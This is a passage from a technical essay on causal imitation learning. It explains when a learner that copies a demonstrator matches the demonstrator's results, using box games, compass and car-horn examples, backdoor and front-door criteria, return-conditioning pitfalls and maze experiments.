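| Stagehand puts the prize where the label is (C → θ) | prize | prize | prize |
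| Inspector puts the label where the prize is (θ → C) | prize | prize | frog |

With the inspector, the learner's prediction goes from always right to always wrong. The demonstrator, who knows where the prize is, finds it in both games.

The Manipulation Theorem of Spirtes and colleagues explains the table. The joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. An outside change to one variable replaces that variable's factor and leaves the others unchanged. In the stagehand's game, the learner relies on P(θ | C), which is one of the unchanged factors. In the inspector's game, the factor for the arrangement is P(θ), and the link between label and prize is in P(C | θ), which the swap replaces. If somebody attached the labels at random instead, the learner would find the prize half the time.

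The target equation did hold for the inspector's game. It covers a change in who chooses X while the labels are still produced as they were in the record. An oven has both kinds of context. Its dial and its thermometer may each reveal the temperature perfectly, but turning the dial changes the temperature, whereas recalibrating the thermometer changes only the reading. An engineer who trains a learner on readings or labels therefore has to make sure that the process producing them stays the same, since anyone who can tamper with them can influence what the learner does.

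### One action per context

If a demonstrator always picks the best action for a given θ, the action is also a function of the context. If x = g(θ) and θ = f(c), then x = g(f(c)), so each context appears in the record with only one action. Positivity then fails for every other action in that context, and we can't use the target equation to determine what those actions would lead to.

In the game with glass lids, the perfect demonstrator opens box 1 when the prize is visible in box 1, and box 2 when it is visible in box 2. The record of these turns is compatible with a world where the wrong box contains a frog and with one where any box the player opens yields a prize. A neural network trained on this record will still output a number for the wrong box. Since every recorded turn ended with a prize, that number may well be close to 1.

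The gap matters if the learner has a different aim from the demonstrator, such as collecting frogs. Occasional errors by the demonstrator would fill part of the gap, but they would also make the demonstrator a worse example to copy.

### Errors that lead outside the record

In tasks with many steps, a single mistake can change all later contexts. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane leaves no record of how to get back from the edge. A learner that drifts to the edge therefore has no demonstrated action for that context. This happens even if every context, recorded or not, determines θ exactly.

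In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. The reasoning is short. Let the task have T steps, and let ε be the probability that the learner errs at any given step in contexts that the demonstrator visits. Assume that after its first mistake, the learner may lose up to one unit of reward at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 can spoil T steps, one at step 2 can spoil T − 1 steps, and so on:

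expected loss ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 units for a 100-step task and about 20 for a 200-step task. A learner that recovered immediately from every mistake would lose at most 0.1 and 0.2 units, respectively.

Later theory has found the square to be too pessimistic in many cases. Counting errors over whole demonstrations instead of single steps gives a better result. Suppose that the demonstrator is deterministic and that the engineer chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. Training keeps a candidate that agrees with the demonstrator throughout n complete demonstrations. If a candidate would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in a demonstration with probability δ, it passes all n with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−δn). Adding up this probability over all bad candidates shows that,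 with probability at least 1 − p, every candidate that passes has

δ ≤ ln(N / p) / n

A departure loses at most T units, so the expected loss is at most T × ln(N / p) / n, which grows in proportion to T. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each, the loss is at most about 1.8 units with 99% confidence.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved a general version in 2024 for behaviour cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. If the total reward has a fixed limit, for example because there is a single reward at the end, their bound need not grow with the length of the task, T. Quadratic growth in T can return if the policy has separate parameters for every step, because ln N then grows with T as well.

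The counting argument relies on exact agreement, which a learner can achieve when it chooses between two boxes but not when it sets a steering angle. For such continuous actions, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie showed in 2025 that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system that damps disturbances by itself, if the learner's policy is smooth and deterministic. Current theory therefore gives much stronger guarantees for discrete choices than for robot control.

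### A function that is almost exact

If f is not quite exact, more demonstrations will not close the remaining gap. The information bound limits this gap for a single decision, but at least one exception becomes likely over a long task. If a fresh label is right 99% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it is right at all 100 steps of a task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

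False evidence is also stronger when exceptions are rare. The coupling term R for going against the label rises from 10 with a 90% label to 100 with a 99% label. A learner that goes against the 99% label by chance and treats its own choice as evidence becomes certain that the label is wrong, although there is still only a 1% chance that it is.

### A function that the learner cannot compute

Looking through a glass lid or reading a label takes little effort. Suppose instead that every turn starts with a card showing two three-digit numbers. The prize is in box 1 if the hundreds digit of their product is below 5, and in box 2 otherwise. The demonstrator multiplies the numbers and opens the box with the prize. If the card shows 347 and 286, the product is 99,242, so the hundreds digit is 2 and the prize is in box 1.

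The record includes the card, so θ is exactly a function of C, and the card even causes the arrangement. But to a learner that can't multiply, the choice that follows the two numbers looks random. It learns to open each box about half the time, as it would if it could see neither the card nor inside the boxes, and it predicts a prize whichever box it opens, because every recorded turn ended with one.

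The target equation therefore has to hold with C replaced by Z = φ(C), the part of the context that the learner extracts. If a feature informs the demonstrator's choice but the learner fails to extract it, that feature is part of the hidden intention for that learner. Processing a context cannot add information about θ, so H(θ | Z) is at least H(θ | C). In the example, H(θ | C) is 0, but H(θ | Z) is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a learner that gets nothing useful from the card. So the same record can satisfy the condition for one learner and violate it for another.

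A large network can memorise which box the demonstrator opened for each recorded card. Its training error then falls to zero, which hides the problem, but it still guesses on new cards. Likewise, the rich observations that Ortega and colleagues mention limit self-delusion only if the learner can recover the task from new observations.

### Decodability in reinforcement-learning theory

A theory in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, rests on the same assumption. There, the hidden state of the world corresponds to θ, the observed history to C, and a function called the decoder to f. The assumption has several versions, which differ in how much of the history the decoder needs.

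In a block Markov decision process, or block MDP, no two states can produce the same observation. One observation therefore identifies the current state, and the learner needs no memory. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) generalises this to m-step decodable processes, in which the last m observations and the actions between them determine the state. A block MDP is the case m = 1. A ball in flight is an example of m = 2, because one photograph shows where the ball is, but it takes two photographs to show how fast it is moving.

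Under this assumption, if a policy uses only the last m steps, its expected future reward also depends only on those steps, so the learner can ignore everything earlier. However, the data and computing time this approach requires grow exponentially with m, according to *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

Cai and colleagues introduce a weaker assumption, the deterministic filter condition. A filter is a rule for updating beliefs about the state. The first observation must reveal the initial state, and the previous state, latest action and new observation must together determine each later state. A learner can then keep track of the state with certainty, even when it depends on an observation made long ago. Block MDPs and m-step decodable processes satisfy the condition. So do processes with a fixed starting state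 and deterministic transitions, even if their observations carry no information about the state, because the actions alone reveal it.

The condition gives a guarantee for expert distillation, in which a learner that sees only observations copies a demonstrator trained in a simulator with access to the true state. Cai and colleagues train the demonstrator and a decoder separately. After training, the learner uses the decoder to infer the state at each step and acts as the demonstrator would in that state. The number of practice episodes and the computing time grow only polynomially with the length of the task, the numbers of states, actions and observations, and the accuracy required. If rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step and the decoder makes any mistake during an episode with probability at most ε, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most Tε,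 where T is the length of the task.

They also show that distillation can fail without the condition. Their measure of how informative observations are, γ, is 1 when the observation reveals the state completely. For any γ between 0 and 1, they construct a problem with one step, two states, two observations and two actions in which the distilled policy is worse than the learner's best available policy. Even with infinite data, the shortfall is at least (1 − γ)/4, minus an arbitrarily small correction. A label that is right with probability q has γ = 2q − 1, so one that is right 90% of the time has γ = 0.8. At that γ, there is a problem in which the shortfall is at least 0.05, minus the same correction, when the greatest possible reward is 1.

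Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study when distillation is worth the risk in *To Distill or Decide?*, comparing it with reinforcement learning that has no access to the hidden state. They use a theoretical model called the perturbed block MDP and experiments on simulated locomotion. Distillation needs less computation, but they note that its failures are well documented.

Two differences limit what these results imply for ordinary recorded demonstrations. First, the simulator supplies the true state during training, so Cai and colleagues can train their decoder on it directly. A record of C, X and Y contains no values of θ, so the learner has to discover f indirectly, by predicting what the demonstrator will do. Even in a block MDP, where a decoder certainly exists, Cai and colleagues list learning without access to the state as computationally harder than supervised learning unless one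 makes further assumptions. Second, the hidden state in these models is a fact about the world, and the reward function is fixed, so a decoder recovers private knowledge but not a private preference.

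## Which variables should the context contain?

If the context determines the hidden intention, adding variables measured before the action does no harm. The demonstrator's action then depends only on the context and on chance, so an extra variable cannot create a new link between action and outcome. Engineers rarely have such a context, and their sensors together reveal only part of the intention. Giving the learner all of these sensor readings sometimes breaks a target equation that held with fewer variables.

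In the previous section, Z denoted the part of the context that the learner extracts. An engineer can also choose Z by passing only some of the observed variables to the learner.

### A compass that the wind deflects

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* gives a one-step example in which a robot has to reach a goal by one of two routes. The sheltered route succeeds with probability 3/4 in any weather, while the exposed route always succeeds in calm air and always fails in wind. During recording, the wind blows on a quarter of the runs, so both routes succeed equally often. Nobody can sense the wind, so the demonstrator has no reason to prefer either route. It takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered route on two runs out of three.

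The learner can't tell which way the robot faces, so the orientation is θ. It does have a compass, but wind reverses the reading. (The published example also varies which side the goal is on. Demonstrator and learner both see this, and it changes none of the numbers below.) The arrows are:

θ → X → Y

θ → compass ← wind → Y

We first leave out the compass. The orientation influences the route, but success depends only on the route and the wind, so the outcome condition from earlier holds. Either route succeeds with probability 3/4, whether the demonstrator or the learner takes it.

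Now give the learner the compass, and suppose that it points to the sheltered route. Either the robot faces that route in calm air, which has probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, or it faces the exposed route in wind, which has probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The air is therefore calm with probability (1/2) / (7/12) = 6/7. A spectator who then sees the demonstrator take the exposed route can work out more. The demonstrator must be facing that route, so the compass is wrong, the wind is blowing and the run will fail:

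P(success | exposed, compass on sheltered) = 0

P(success | do(exposed), compass on sheltered) = 6/7

If the compass points to the exposed route instead, the two probabilities for that route are 1 and 3/5. Adding an observed variable has created a large difference between probabilities that were equal without it.

The compass is a collider, a variable at which two arrowheads meet along a trail. Here the trail is X ← θ → compass ← wind → Y. A collider blocks its trail unless someone conditions on it or on one of its effects. The orientation θ and the wind are independent, but conditioning on the compass reading makes each evidence about the other, which opens the trail from action to outcome. If the learner could also see the orientation, conditioning on θ would block the trail and the compass would be harmless.

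The table gives each policy's probability of success, first with the wind as it was during recording and then with wind on three quarters of the runs.

| Policy | Wind on 1/4 of runs | Wind on 3/4 of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Copies the route frequencies, without the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Always takes the sheltered route | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Copies the route frequencies for each compass reading | 0.721 | 0.517 |
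| Always goes where the compass points | 0.688 | 0.396 |

A learner that follows the compass is more likely to take the exposed route when the wind is blowing. In the recorded conditions, the wind blows on two fifths of the runs where the compass points to that route, compared with a quarter of all runs. The resulting loss is small enough to be mistaken for noise in a test, but it grows when the weather changes. The learner that ignores the compass matches the demonstrator however often the wind blows, because its choices, like the demonstrator's, are independent of the wind.

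The compass contains useful information. When it points to the sheltered route, the exposed one succeeds with probability 6/7, which is better than 3/4. A planner who knew the graph and the frequency of wind could succeed on 13 out of 16 runs by always going against the compass. An imitator learns to follow the compass instead, because the demonstrator usually does.

Reweighting the record does not help either. Many methods make behaviour cloning more robust by giving some recorded situations more weight than others. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* proves that a broad class of these methods returns the same compass-following policy here. At every reading, the demonstrator most often chooses the route the compass points to, and changing the weights of the readings does not change this.

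### A test for a single action

Zhang and colleagues turn Pearl's exchange rule, described earlier, into a test for choosing Z. The learner may use only variables that it observes before acting and that the action does not affect. Among these, it needs a set Z such that

X and Y are independent given Z in the graph without the arrows that leave X.

Such a set Z is called π-backdoor admissible. If one exists, a learner that copies P(X | Z) obtains the same distribution of outcomes as the demonstrator. This follows from the earlier two-line proof with Z in place of C. In the compass example, the empty set is admissible, but the set that contains only the compass is not.

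If the learner observes every direct cause of the action, and no hidden variable affects both the action and another variable in the graph, those direct causes form an admissible set, so no search is needed. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a causal justification for ordinary behaviour cloning.

The test is also complete, meaning that if no admissible set exists, then in some world that fits the graph the learner cannot guarantee the demonstrator's results. Their example concerns drones that film a motorway from above. A driver reacts to the brake light of the car in front, which the aerial video does not show, and the light also affects how good the reaction is. In the numerical version, every variable is 0 or 1. The light is on with probability 1/2 whatever the video shows, and for each combination of video and light, one of two accelerations is right. The demonstrator always picks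 the right one and gets an expected reward of 1, while the learner gets 0.5 under any policy.

Completeness is a claim about what the graph can guarantee. The learner can still succeed in some worlds that fit a failing graph, as the earlier game with cancelling effects shows.

Matching the demonstrator's results also differs from predicting the effect of each action. An engineer may be able to compute every action's effect even when no policy does as well as the demonstrator. In other tasks, copying provably reproduces the demonstrator's rewards even though they aren't recorded and their size is unknown.

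Zhang and colleagues tried the test on a version of the motorway task in which the hidden light no longer affects the reward. They combined recorded car trajectories with a synthetic reward and added the braking of a car in the left lane to the learner's observations. That car responds to both the hidden brake light and the weather, which also affects the reward, so its braking is a collider like the compass. The total absolute difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's reward distributions was 0.0018 when the learner used only the speed of the car in front and 0.2937 when it also used the left-hand car's braking.

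### Using the recorded frequencies

When no admissible set exists, the actual probabilities in the record can still make imitation possible. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which θ is 1 on 90% of turns. The demonstrator sees θ and sets X to the opposite value on 90% of turns. An intermediate variable M then takes the value of X, again on 90% of turns. The outcome is a success, Y = 1, if M differs from θ. The demonstrator therefore succeeds if both steps go right or both go wrong:

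P(Y = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

No set of variables blocks the trail X ← θ → Y. But θ is usually 1, so a learner that always sets X to 0 chooses a value different from θ as often as the demonstrator does, and it also succeeds with probability 0.82.

The learner can discover this without seeing θ if the record contains X, M and Y. No hidden variable links X to M, so P(m | x) is already the effect of X on M. For the effect of M on Y, the only back-door path is M ← X ← θ → Y, and conditioning on X blocks it. Putting the two steps together gives Pearl's front-door formula:

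P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) × P(x′)

In the record, X is 0 on 82% of turns. When M = 0, the success rate is 0.81/0.82 on turns with X = 0 and 0.5 on turns with X = 1. The inner sum is therefore 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9 for M = 0, and it is 0.1 for M = 1. Setting X to 0 leads to M = 0 on 90% of turns, so the learner's probability of success is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the demonstrator is less accurate and picks the opposite of θ on only 70% of turns, the recorded success rate falls to 0.66. The learner then has to mix actions to match that rate. Always choosing 0 would give a success rate of 0.82 and always choosing 1 would give 0.18, so the learner chooses 0 with probability 0.75.

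The learner aims to match 0.66, even though 0.82 is available, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the true reward is missing from the record. The learner has to work with a surrogate, a recorded variable through which all of the action's influence on the reward passes. It has no information about which values of the surrogate are good, so the only safe aim is to reproduce their frequencies. Even that can be impossible. A demonstrator who always picked the opposite of θ would succeed on 90% of turns, and no mixture of two actions that succeed on 82% and 18% of turns can match this.

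In an experiment with the same kind of structure, the researchers replaced the intermediate variable with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a neural model of the whole process and searched for a policy that reproduced the surrogate's frequencies. The distance between this policy's reward distribution and the demonstrator's was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for behaviour cloning.

### The car horn

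The learner should ignore the compass. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an opposite example, where the learner needs variables that the demonstrator never looks at. A driver looks ahead and listens for horns from cars behind and to the side. The recording has pictures from all three directions but no sound, so the horn is θ.

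Let F, B and S stand for the traffic in front, behind and to the side. Each is independently 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The horn equals F + B + S modulo 2, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The driver sets X equal to the horn. The reward is 1 if X equals F + B + S modulo 2 and 0 otherwise, so the driver always earns 1.

A naive engineer might reason that the driver only looks ahead, and so give the learner only the forward camera. Knowing F says nothing about whether the total is odd, so P(X = 1 | F) = 1/2 and the cloned policy is a coin flip. There are eight equally likely combinations of F, B and S:

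E[Y | do(copy P(X | F))] = 8 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 0.5

With all three cameras, the horn is a function of what the learner sees. Each combination then appears in the record with a single action, which is the right one:

E[Y | do(copy P(X | F, B, S))] = 8 × 1/8 × 1 = 1

Adding only the rear camera to the forward one doesn't help, because every policy earns 0.5 without the side view. No single camera's picture, and no pair of pictures, is correlated with the driver's action, so an engineer who screened the variables one by one would discard all three.

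### Several actions in a row

In a longer task, each action needs its own set of variables, and the right set for one action can depend on the sets chosen for later ones. Kumor and colleagues handle this by working backwards from the last action. Call the actions X₁ to Xₙ and choose for each Xᵢ a set Zᵢ of variables that the learner observes before it. To check Xᵢ, redraw the graph with the learner in charge of all later actions, so that each later action receives arrows from its own set and from nothing else. The choice of sets is valid if every action meets at least one of these conditions in its redrawn graph:

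- Xᵢ and Y are independent given Zᵢ after one deletes the arrows that leave Xᵢ.
- Xᵢ has no influence on Y.

For the last action, the independence condition is the same as the single-action test. The influence condition allows an early action that the learner is bound to get wrong, as long as a later action makes the mistake irrelevant.

A two-step box game has the same structure as one of their examples. The demonstrator knows which of two boxes holds the prize and chalks a cross on it. The lids then turn to glass, and the demonstrator opens the box with the cross. A learner doesn't know where the prize is at first, so it has to place its cross at random. It finds the prize half the time if it has learnt to open the box with the cross, but every time if it has learnt to open the box in which it can see the prize, because the cross then has no effect on which box it opens.

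In the record, the cross and the visible prize are always on the same box, so a learner that receives both has no example of what to do when they are on different boxes. This happens on half of the learner's own turns. The criterion avoids the problem by leaving the cross out of the set of variables for the last action. If the lids turned to glass only after the box was open, no choice of sets would work.

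The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, but Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a valid choice in polynomial time if there is one. They also prove that the sequential criterion is complete. Both results assume that the engineer knows the causal graph.

They tested the criterion on four small graphs, each with two actions. For each graph, they generated 10,000 random sets of probabilities, replaced the demonstrator with a cloned policy, and measured how much the average outcome changed. The table gives the mean absolute difference in percent.

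| Difficulty built into the graph | Sequential criterion | Only the demonstrator's inputs that the learner sees | Everything the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observed variable is harmful | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| The learner needs a variable that the demonstrator does not use | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A later action has to make up for an earlier one | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| No valid choice exists | reports failure | 0.19 | 0.19 |

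Differences of about 0.05 are sampling noise. Both simple rules fail on some graphs, and neither detects when the task is impossible. The losses are tiny, though, because randomly drawn probabilities rarely combine as they do in the car-horn example, where the wrong context halves the reward. The graph alone shows whether a loss is possible, but not how large it would be.

### The maze experiments

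*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* extends this approach to simulated robots that walk through mazes for up to 2,000 steps. An ant-like robot with eight joints walks in gusts of wind, and its learner receives readings from a compass that the wind deflects instead of the robot's true orientation. A humanoid with 21 joints walks during earth tremors, and its learner receives readings from a vibration sensor that the tremors disturb instead of the speed of the body's centre of mass. The researchers trained four imitation methods, each with and without the misleading sensor, and changed the pattern of wind or tremors between training and testing.

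The table shows the percentage of test runs in which two of the methods reached the goal. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) gives demonstrated steps a reward of 1 and the learner's own steps a reward of 0, then trains the learner by reinforcement learning.

| Maze | Demonstrator | Cloning, all sensors | Cloning, sensor left out | SQIL, all sensors | SQIL, sensor left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
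| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

For the ant, cloning failed completely with one bad sensor and came close to the demonstrator without it. Little can be concluded from the humanoid results in the large maze, since the demonstrator rarely succeeded and the two cloning scores are within sampling error of each other. Even with the right sensors, cloning fell further behind as the mazes grew, because its small errors compounded.

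The change in the wind accounts for much of the collapse. When the wind stayed as it was in the demonstrations, three of the methods did about as well with the compass as without it, and sometimes slightly better. With the wind's effect on the compass at 15% of full strength in the medium maze, cloning reached the goal on 47.7% of runs with the compass and 80.6% without it. But GAIL, an adversarial method, did slightly better with the compass, at 80.5% compared with 76.6%. At half strength, SQIL's success rate with the compass had already fallen to zero. A mildly misleading sensor can therefore be worth keeping if it helps reveal something the learner lacks and conditions stay stable.

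The mazes do not strictly satisfy the sequential criterion, because the learner never sees the orientation. Leaving out the compass removes one source of error but does not guarantee that the learner will match the demonstrator's results. Computing the sets for all 2,000 steps took about four hours, so the researchers computed them for a short window and reused the pattern. They prove this is valid if causal influences and hidden links reach back no further than the window and the structure is the same at every step. In the large ant maze, windows of one to ten steps worked best. Most methods did clearly worse with no past steps, and the performance of the reinforcement-learning methods collapsed with a hundred steps.

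### Independence in some contexts only

A causal graph has an arrow from θ to the action X if θ influences X in at least one context. Suppose a learner cannot see the speed limit, which is 50 or 80 km/h equally often. The driver travels at the limit on an empty road, but at 20 km/h in a traffic jam, whatever the limit. Let Y record whether the car keeps to the limit without holding others up.

In the jam, the action doesn't depend on θ, so the coupling term R is 1 and the target equation holds. On the empty road, R is 2 for the speed that matches the limit and 0 for the other, and a copying learner picks the wrong speed half the time. If 70% of the driving is in jams, the learner succeeds 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time, and all of its failures are on empty roads. An engineer could therefore let the learner drive in jams and leave the empty roads to a person. The ordinary graph contains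 both θ → X and θ → Y, so the single-action test only shows that imitation can fail.

Fateme Jamshidi, Sina Akbari and Negar Kiyavash studied this kind of independence in 2023, under the name context-specific independence. Knowing about such independences can make imitation possible where the graph alone rules it out. For example, the target equation holds everywhere if every context removes at least one of the two arrows that leave θ. However, they proved that deciding whether imitation is feasible becomes NP-hard with this extra knowledge, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They also gave a graphical condition for feasibility that is always necessary, and is sufficient under a further assumption about the graph.

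### A desired result as context

Some learners receive a goal or a target score along with their observations. A well-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. During training, the network learns to predict each recorded action from the history and the return, which is the total reward that followed. After training, the engineer enters a high return, and the network produces the actions that were followed by such returns in the training data.

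The return breaks the rule that the context must precede the action. In the recorded data, it is a consequence of both the action and everything else that affected the outcome, so it is a collider. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a target return is itself an action by the learner. If the return G depends on a hidden θ, conditioning on G = g misleads the learner about θ, because it treats a return the learner chose as one the learner observed.

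A small gamble shows the effect. Box 1 always holds 6 coins. Box 2 holds 10 coins on one turn in ten and is otherwise empty, so it is worth 1 coin on average. Consider first a demonstrator who knows nothing about the contents and opens each box half the time. Out of 1,000 turns, 500 yield 6 coins, 50 yield 10 coins and 450 yield nothing. Every turn with 10 coins is a turn on which the demonstrator opened box 2:

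P(X = 2 | G = 10) = 1

A learner asked for 10 coins therefore always opens box 2 and averages 1 coin. Asked for 6 coins, it always opens box 1 and gets 6. More demonstrations would not change this.

If the demonstrator instead knows when box 2 is full and opens it only then, the record contains 10 coins on a tenth of the turns and 6 on the rest. P(X = 2 | G = 10) is still 1, so the learner that conditions on G = 10 always opens box 2 and again averages 1 coin per turn.

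| Average number of coins | Demonstrator knows nothing | Demonstrator knows when box 2 is full |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Learner that copies without a target | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Learner that asks for 6 coins | 6 | 6 |
| Learner that asks for 10 coins | 1 | 1 |

A goal is a dangerous context when an engineer fills it in afterwards from what happened. But if somebody says "mug" before the demonstrator acts and the record includes the word, the goal is an ordinary observation that influenced the action.

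In 2022, Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba showed that return-conditioning can choose bad actions in random environments, no matter how much data it has, because it credits actions for results that were due to luck. The same year, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that it finds a near-optimal policy if the environment is nearly deterministic and the data contain enough examples of the requested return. These assumptions are stronger than those classical reinforcement-learning methods need.

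Later methods are meant to remove luck from the target. Paster and colleagues grouped similar recorded sequences and conditioned on each group's average return. Sherry Yang and colleagues conditioned on a learned summary of the future, trained to leave out whatever the agent cannot control. In 2024 Xiaohang Tang and colleagues replaced the recorded returns with estimates of a policy's return against the worst-case opponent.

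Averaging works in the gamble if the demonstrator doesn't know whether box 2 is full. The recorded returns then average 6 coins for box 1 and 1 for box 2, so a learner that picks the box with the higher average opens box 1. An informed demonstrator opens box 2 only when it is full, so the recorded average for box 2 is 10. The learner would then choose box 2 but average only 1 coin.

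## Why do imitation-learning papers assume this without saying so?

Most imitation-learning papers don't use a causal graph and knowledge of the task to choose a context, because their notation already assumes that the observed state is sufficient. They model the demonstrator as a policy π(x | c), which gives the probability of each action x in each state c, and they give the learner the same c. In this model, the demonstrator's actions depend only on the state and chance, so no hidden intention influences them. Ortega describes causal sufficiency as the typical, tacit assumption of the field.

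### Where the assumption enters

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), one of the standard methods. The learner acts, the demonstrator supplies the right action for every state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. This addresses errors that take the learner to states missing from the original demonstrations. The paper's introduction refers to the "states/observations" that the demonstrator encounters, as if the two words were interchangeable. The algorithm's data are pairs (c, π*(c)), where π* is the demonstrator's policy. Writing the action as π*(c) assumes that the demonstrator acts on c alone. If the demonstrator also acted on θ, the second entry would be π*(c, θ), and the same state could come with different actions on different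 occasions.

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the learner trains until the two are hard to tell apart. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) defines Π as the set of all stationary policies that choose actions given states. The learner searches this set, and the paper's theory treats the demonstrator's policy as a member of it. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, so this also excludes a demonstrator whose actions depend on memory of earlier steps.

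Recent papers use the same form. *Composite Gaussian Processes Flows for Learning Discontinuous Multimodal Policies* (2025) writes the probability of a demonstration as a product, with one factor π(x | c) for each action and one for each change of state. A θ that lasted throughout the demonstration would make the actions dependent on one another even given the contexts, so the product would be wrong. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a Markov decision process with demonstrations given as state-action pairs, which it calls the typical setting. It specifies that people provide these demonstrations but does not discuss whether a person acts on the state alone.

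Papers that name the assumption mostly do so to relax it. Zhang and colleagues point out that both behaviour cloning and methods that infer a reward rely on the demonstrator's inputs being "fully observed". Kumor and colleagues call it somewhat stringent to require that the imitator's senses perfectly match the demonstrator's. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, the standard versions of SQIL and of IQ-Learn, another widely used method, assume no unobserved confounders. In *IDIL*, Seo and Unhelkar (2024) raise the same objection about preferences. Several people who clear the same table may start with different blocks, and a policy that depends only on the visible blocks cannot represent that choice.

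### Why a fully observed process forgives the omission

In a Markov decision process, a hidden intention can influence the demonstrator's action, but it does not directly affect the next state. So if the outcome Y is the next state, the outcome condition from earlier holds at every step.

A stronger result follows for whole tasks. Let Cₜ be the state at step t and Xₜ the action. The record may come from any number of demonstrators with different aims, and each may change their mind along the way. P is the distribution in the record and Q is the distribution when the learner acts. At step t in state c, the learner takes action x with probability P(Xₜ = x | Cₜ = c), the frequency in the record for that state and that step. The claim is that, for every t,

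Q(Cₜ = c, Xₜ = x) = P(Cₜ = c, Xₜ = x)

The proof is by induction. At the first step, the learner starts from the same distribution of states as the demonstrators, so Q(C₁ = c) = P(C₁ = c). Now suppose that the state frequencies agree at step t. The learner copies the action frequencies, so the pairs agree too:

Q(Cₜ = c, Xₜ = x) = Q(Cₜ = c) × P(Xₜ = x | Cₜ = c) = P(Cₜ = c, Xₜ = x)

Let T(c′ | c, x) be the probability that action x leads from state c to state c′. Then

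Q(Cₜ₊₁ = c′) = Σ_c,x Q(Cₜ = c, Xₜ = x) × T(c′ | c, x)

P(Cₜ₊₁ = c′) = Σ_c,x P(Cₜ = c, Xₜ = x) × T(c′ | c, x)

The right-hand sides are equal, so the state frequencies agree at step t + 1, and the same argument applies to each later step. The proof requires a Markov decision process at the second line. If θ affected the next state, the record would have P(c′ | c, x) in place of T(c′ | c, x), and P(c′ | c, x) would include whatever the demonstrators' choices reveal about θ.

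The learner therefore earns the same total reward as the demonstrators on average, provided the reward at each step depends only on the state, the action and the step. Ortega's own example covers only a demonstrator who acts optimally in a Markov decision process, whose policy is then a function of the visible state. The induction also covers demonstrators who are careless, inconsistent or at odds with one another.

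A version of this result holds for learners that don't know which step they are at. Ho and Ermon use the occupancy measure, the expected number of times an agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits Borkar with proving in 1988 that, for any policy, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same occupancy measure. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) extends this to any discount factor, and even to the case without discounting, as long as the measure is σ-finite, meaning it splits into countably many finite pieces.

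These results largely explain why papers don't state the assumption. A researcher who models a task as a Markov decision process and cares about average reward loses nothing by leaving θ out. But the variables a paper calls the state may not be the full state. For example, the floor may be icy on some days, which the demonstrator can feel and the learner can't.

### One demonstrator goes left, the other goes right

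Matching frequencies achieves less than it sounds. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) illustrates this with a demonstrator who randomly picks left or right at the start and keeps going that way. We can check a small case by hand with two demonstrators who each provide half of the record.

A corridor has three positions, 1, 2 and 3, with an exit at each end. Every run starts at a random position and has a limit of three steps. One demonstrator always walks left and the other always walks right, so both always get out in time.

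Suppose first that the learner sees its position and the step number. At step 1, it goes left or right with equal probability. At step 2, everyone still at position 1 is walking left and everyone at position 3 is walking right, but position 2 has one person walking in each direction. A learner that went right from position 1 is now at position 2, where it turns back half the time. It still gets out at step 3. By the induction proof, it is at each position at each step as often as the demonstrators were, yet one run in six contains a turn that neither demonstrator made.

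If the step number is hidden, the record has three left-walkers at position 1 for every right-walker, because left-walkers pass through it from all three starting positions. The learner therefore goes left there with probability 3/4. At position 3 it goes right with probability 3/4, and at position 2 it picks a direction at random. Starting from position 1 or 3, it gets out within three steps with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 15/16. Starting from position 2, the probability is 3/4, so the average over the three starting positions is 7/8.

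| | Gets out within three steps | Turns round at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 100% | 0% |
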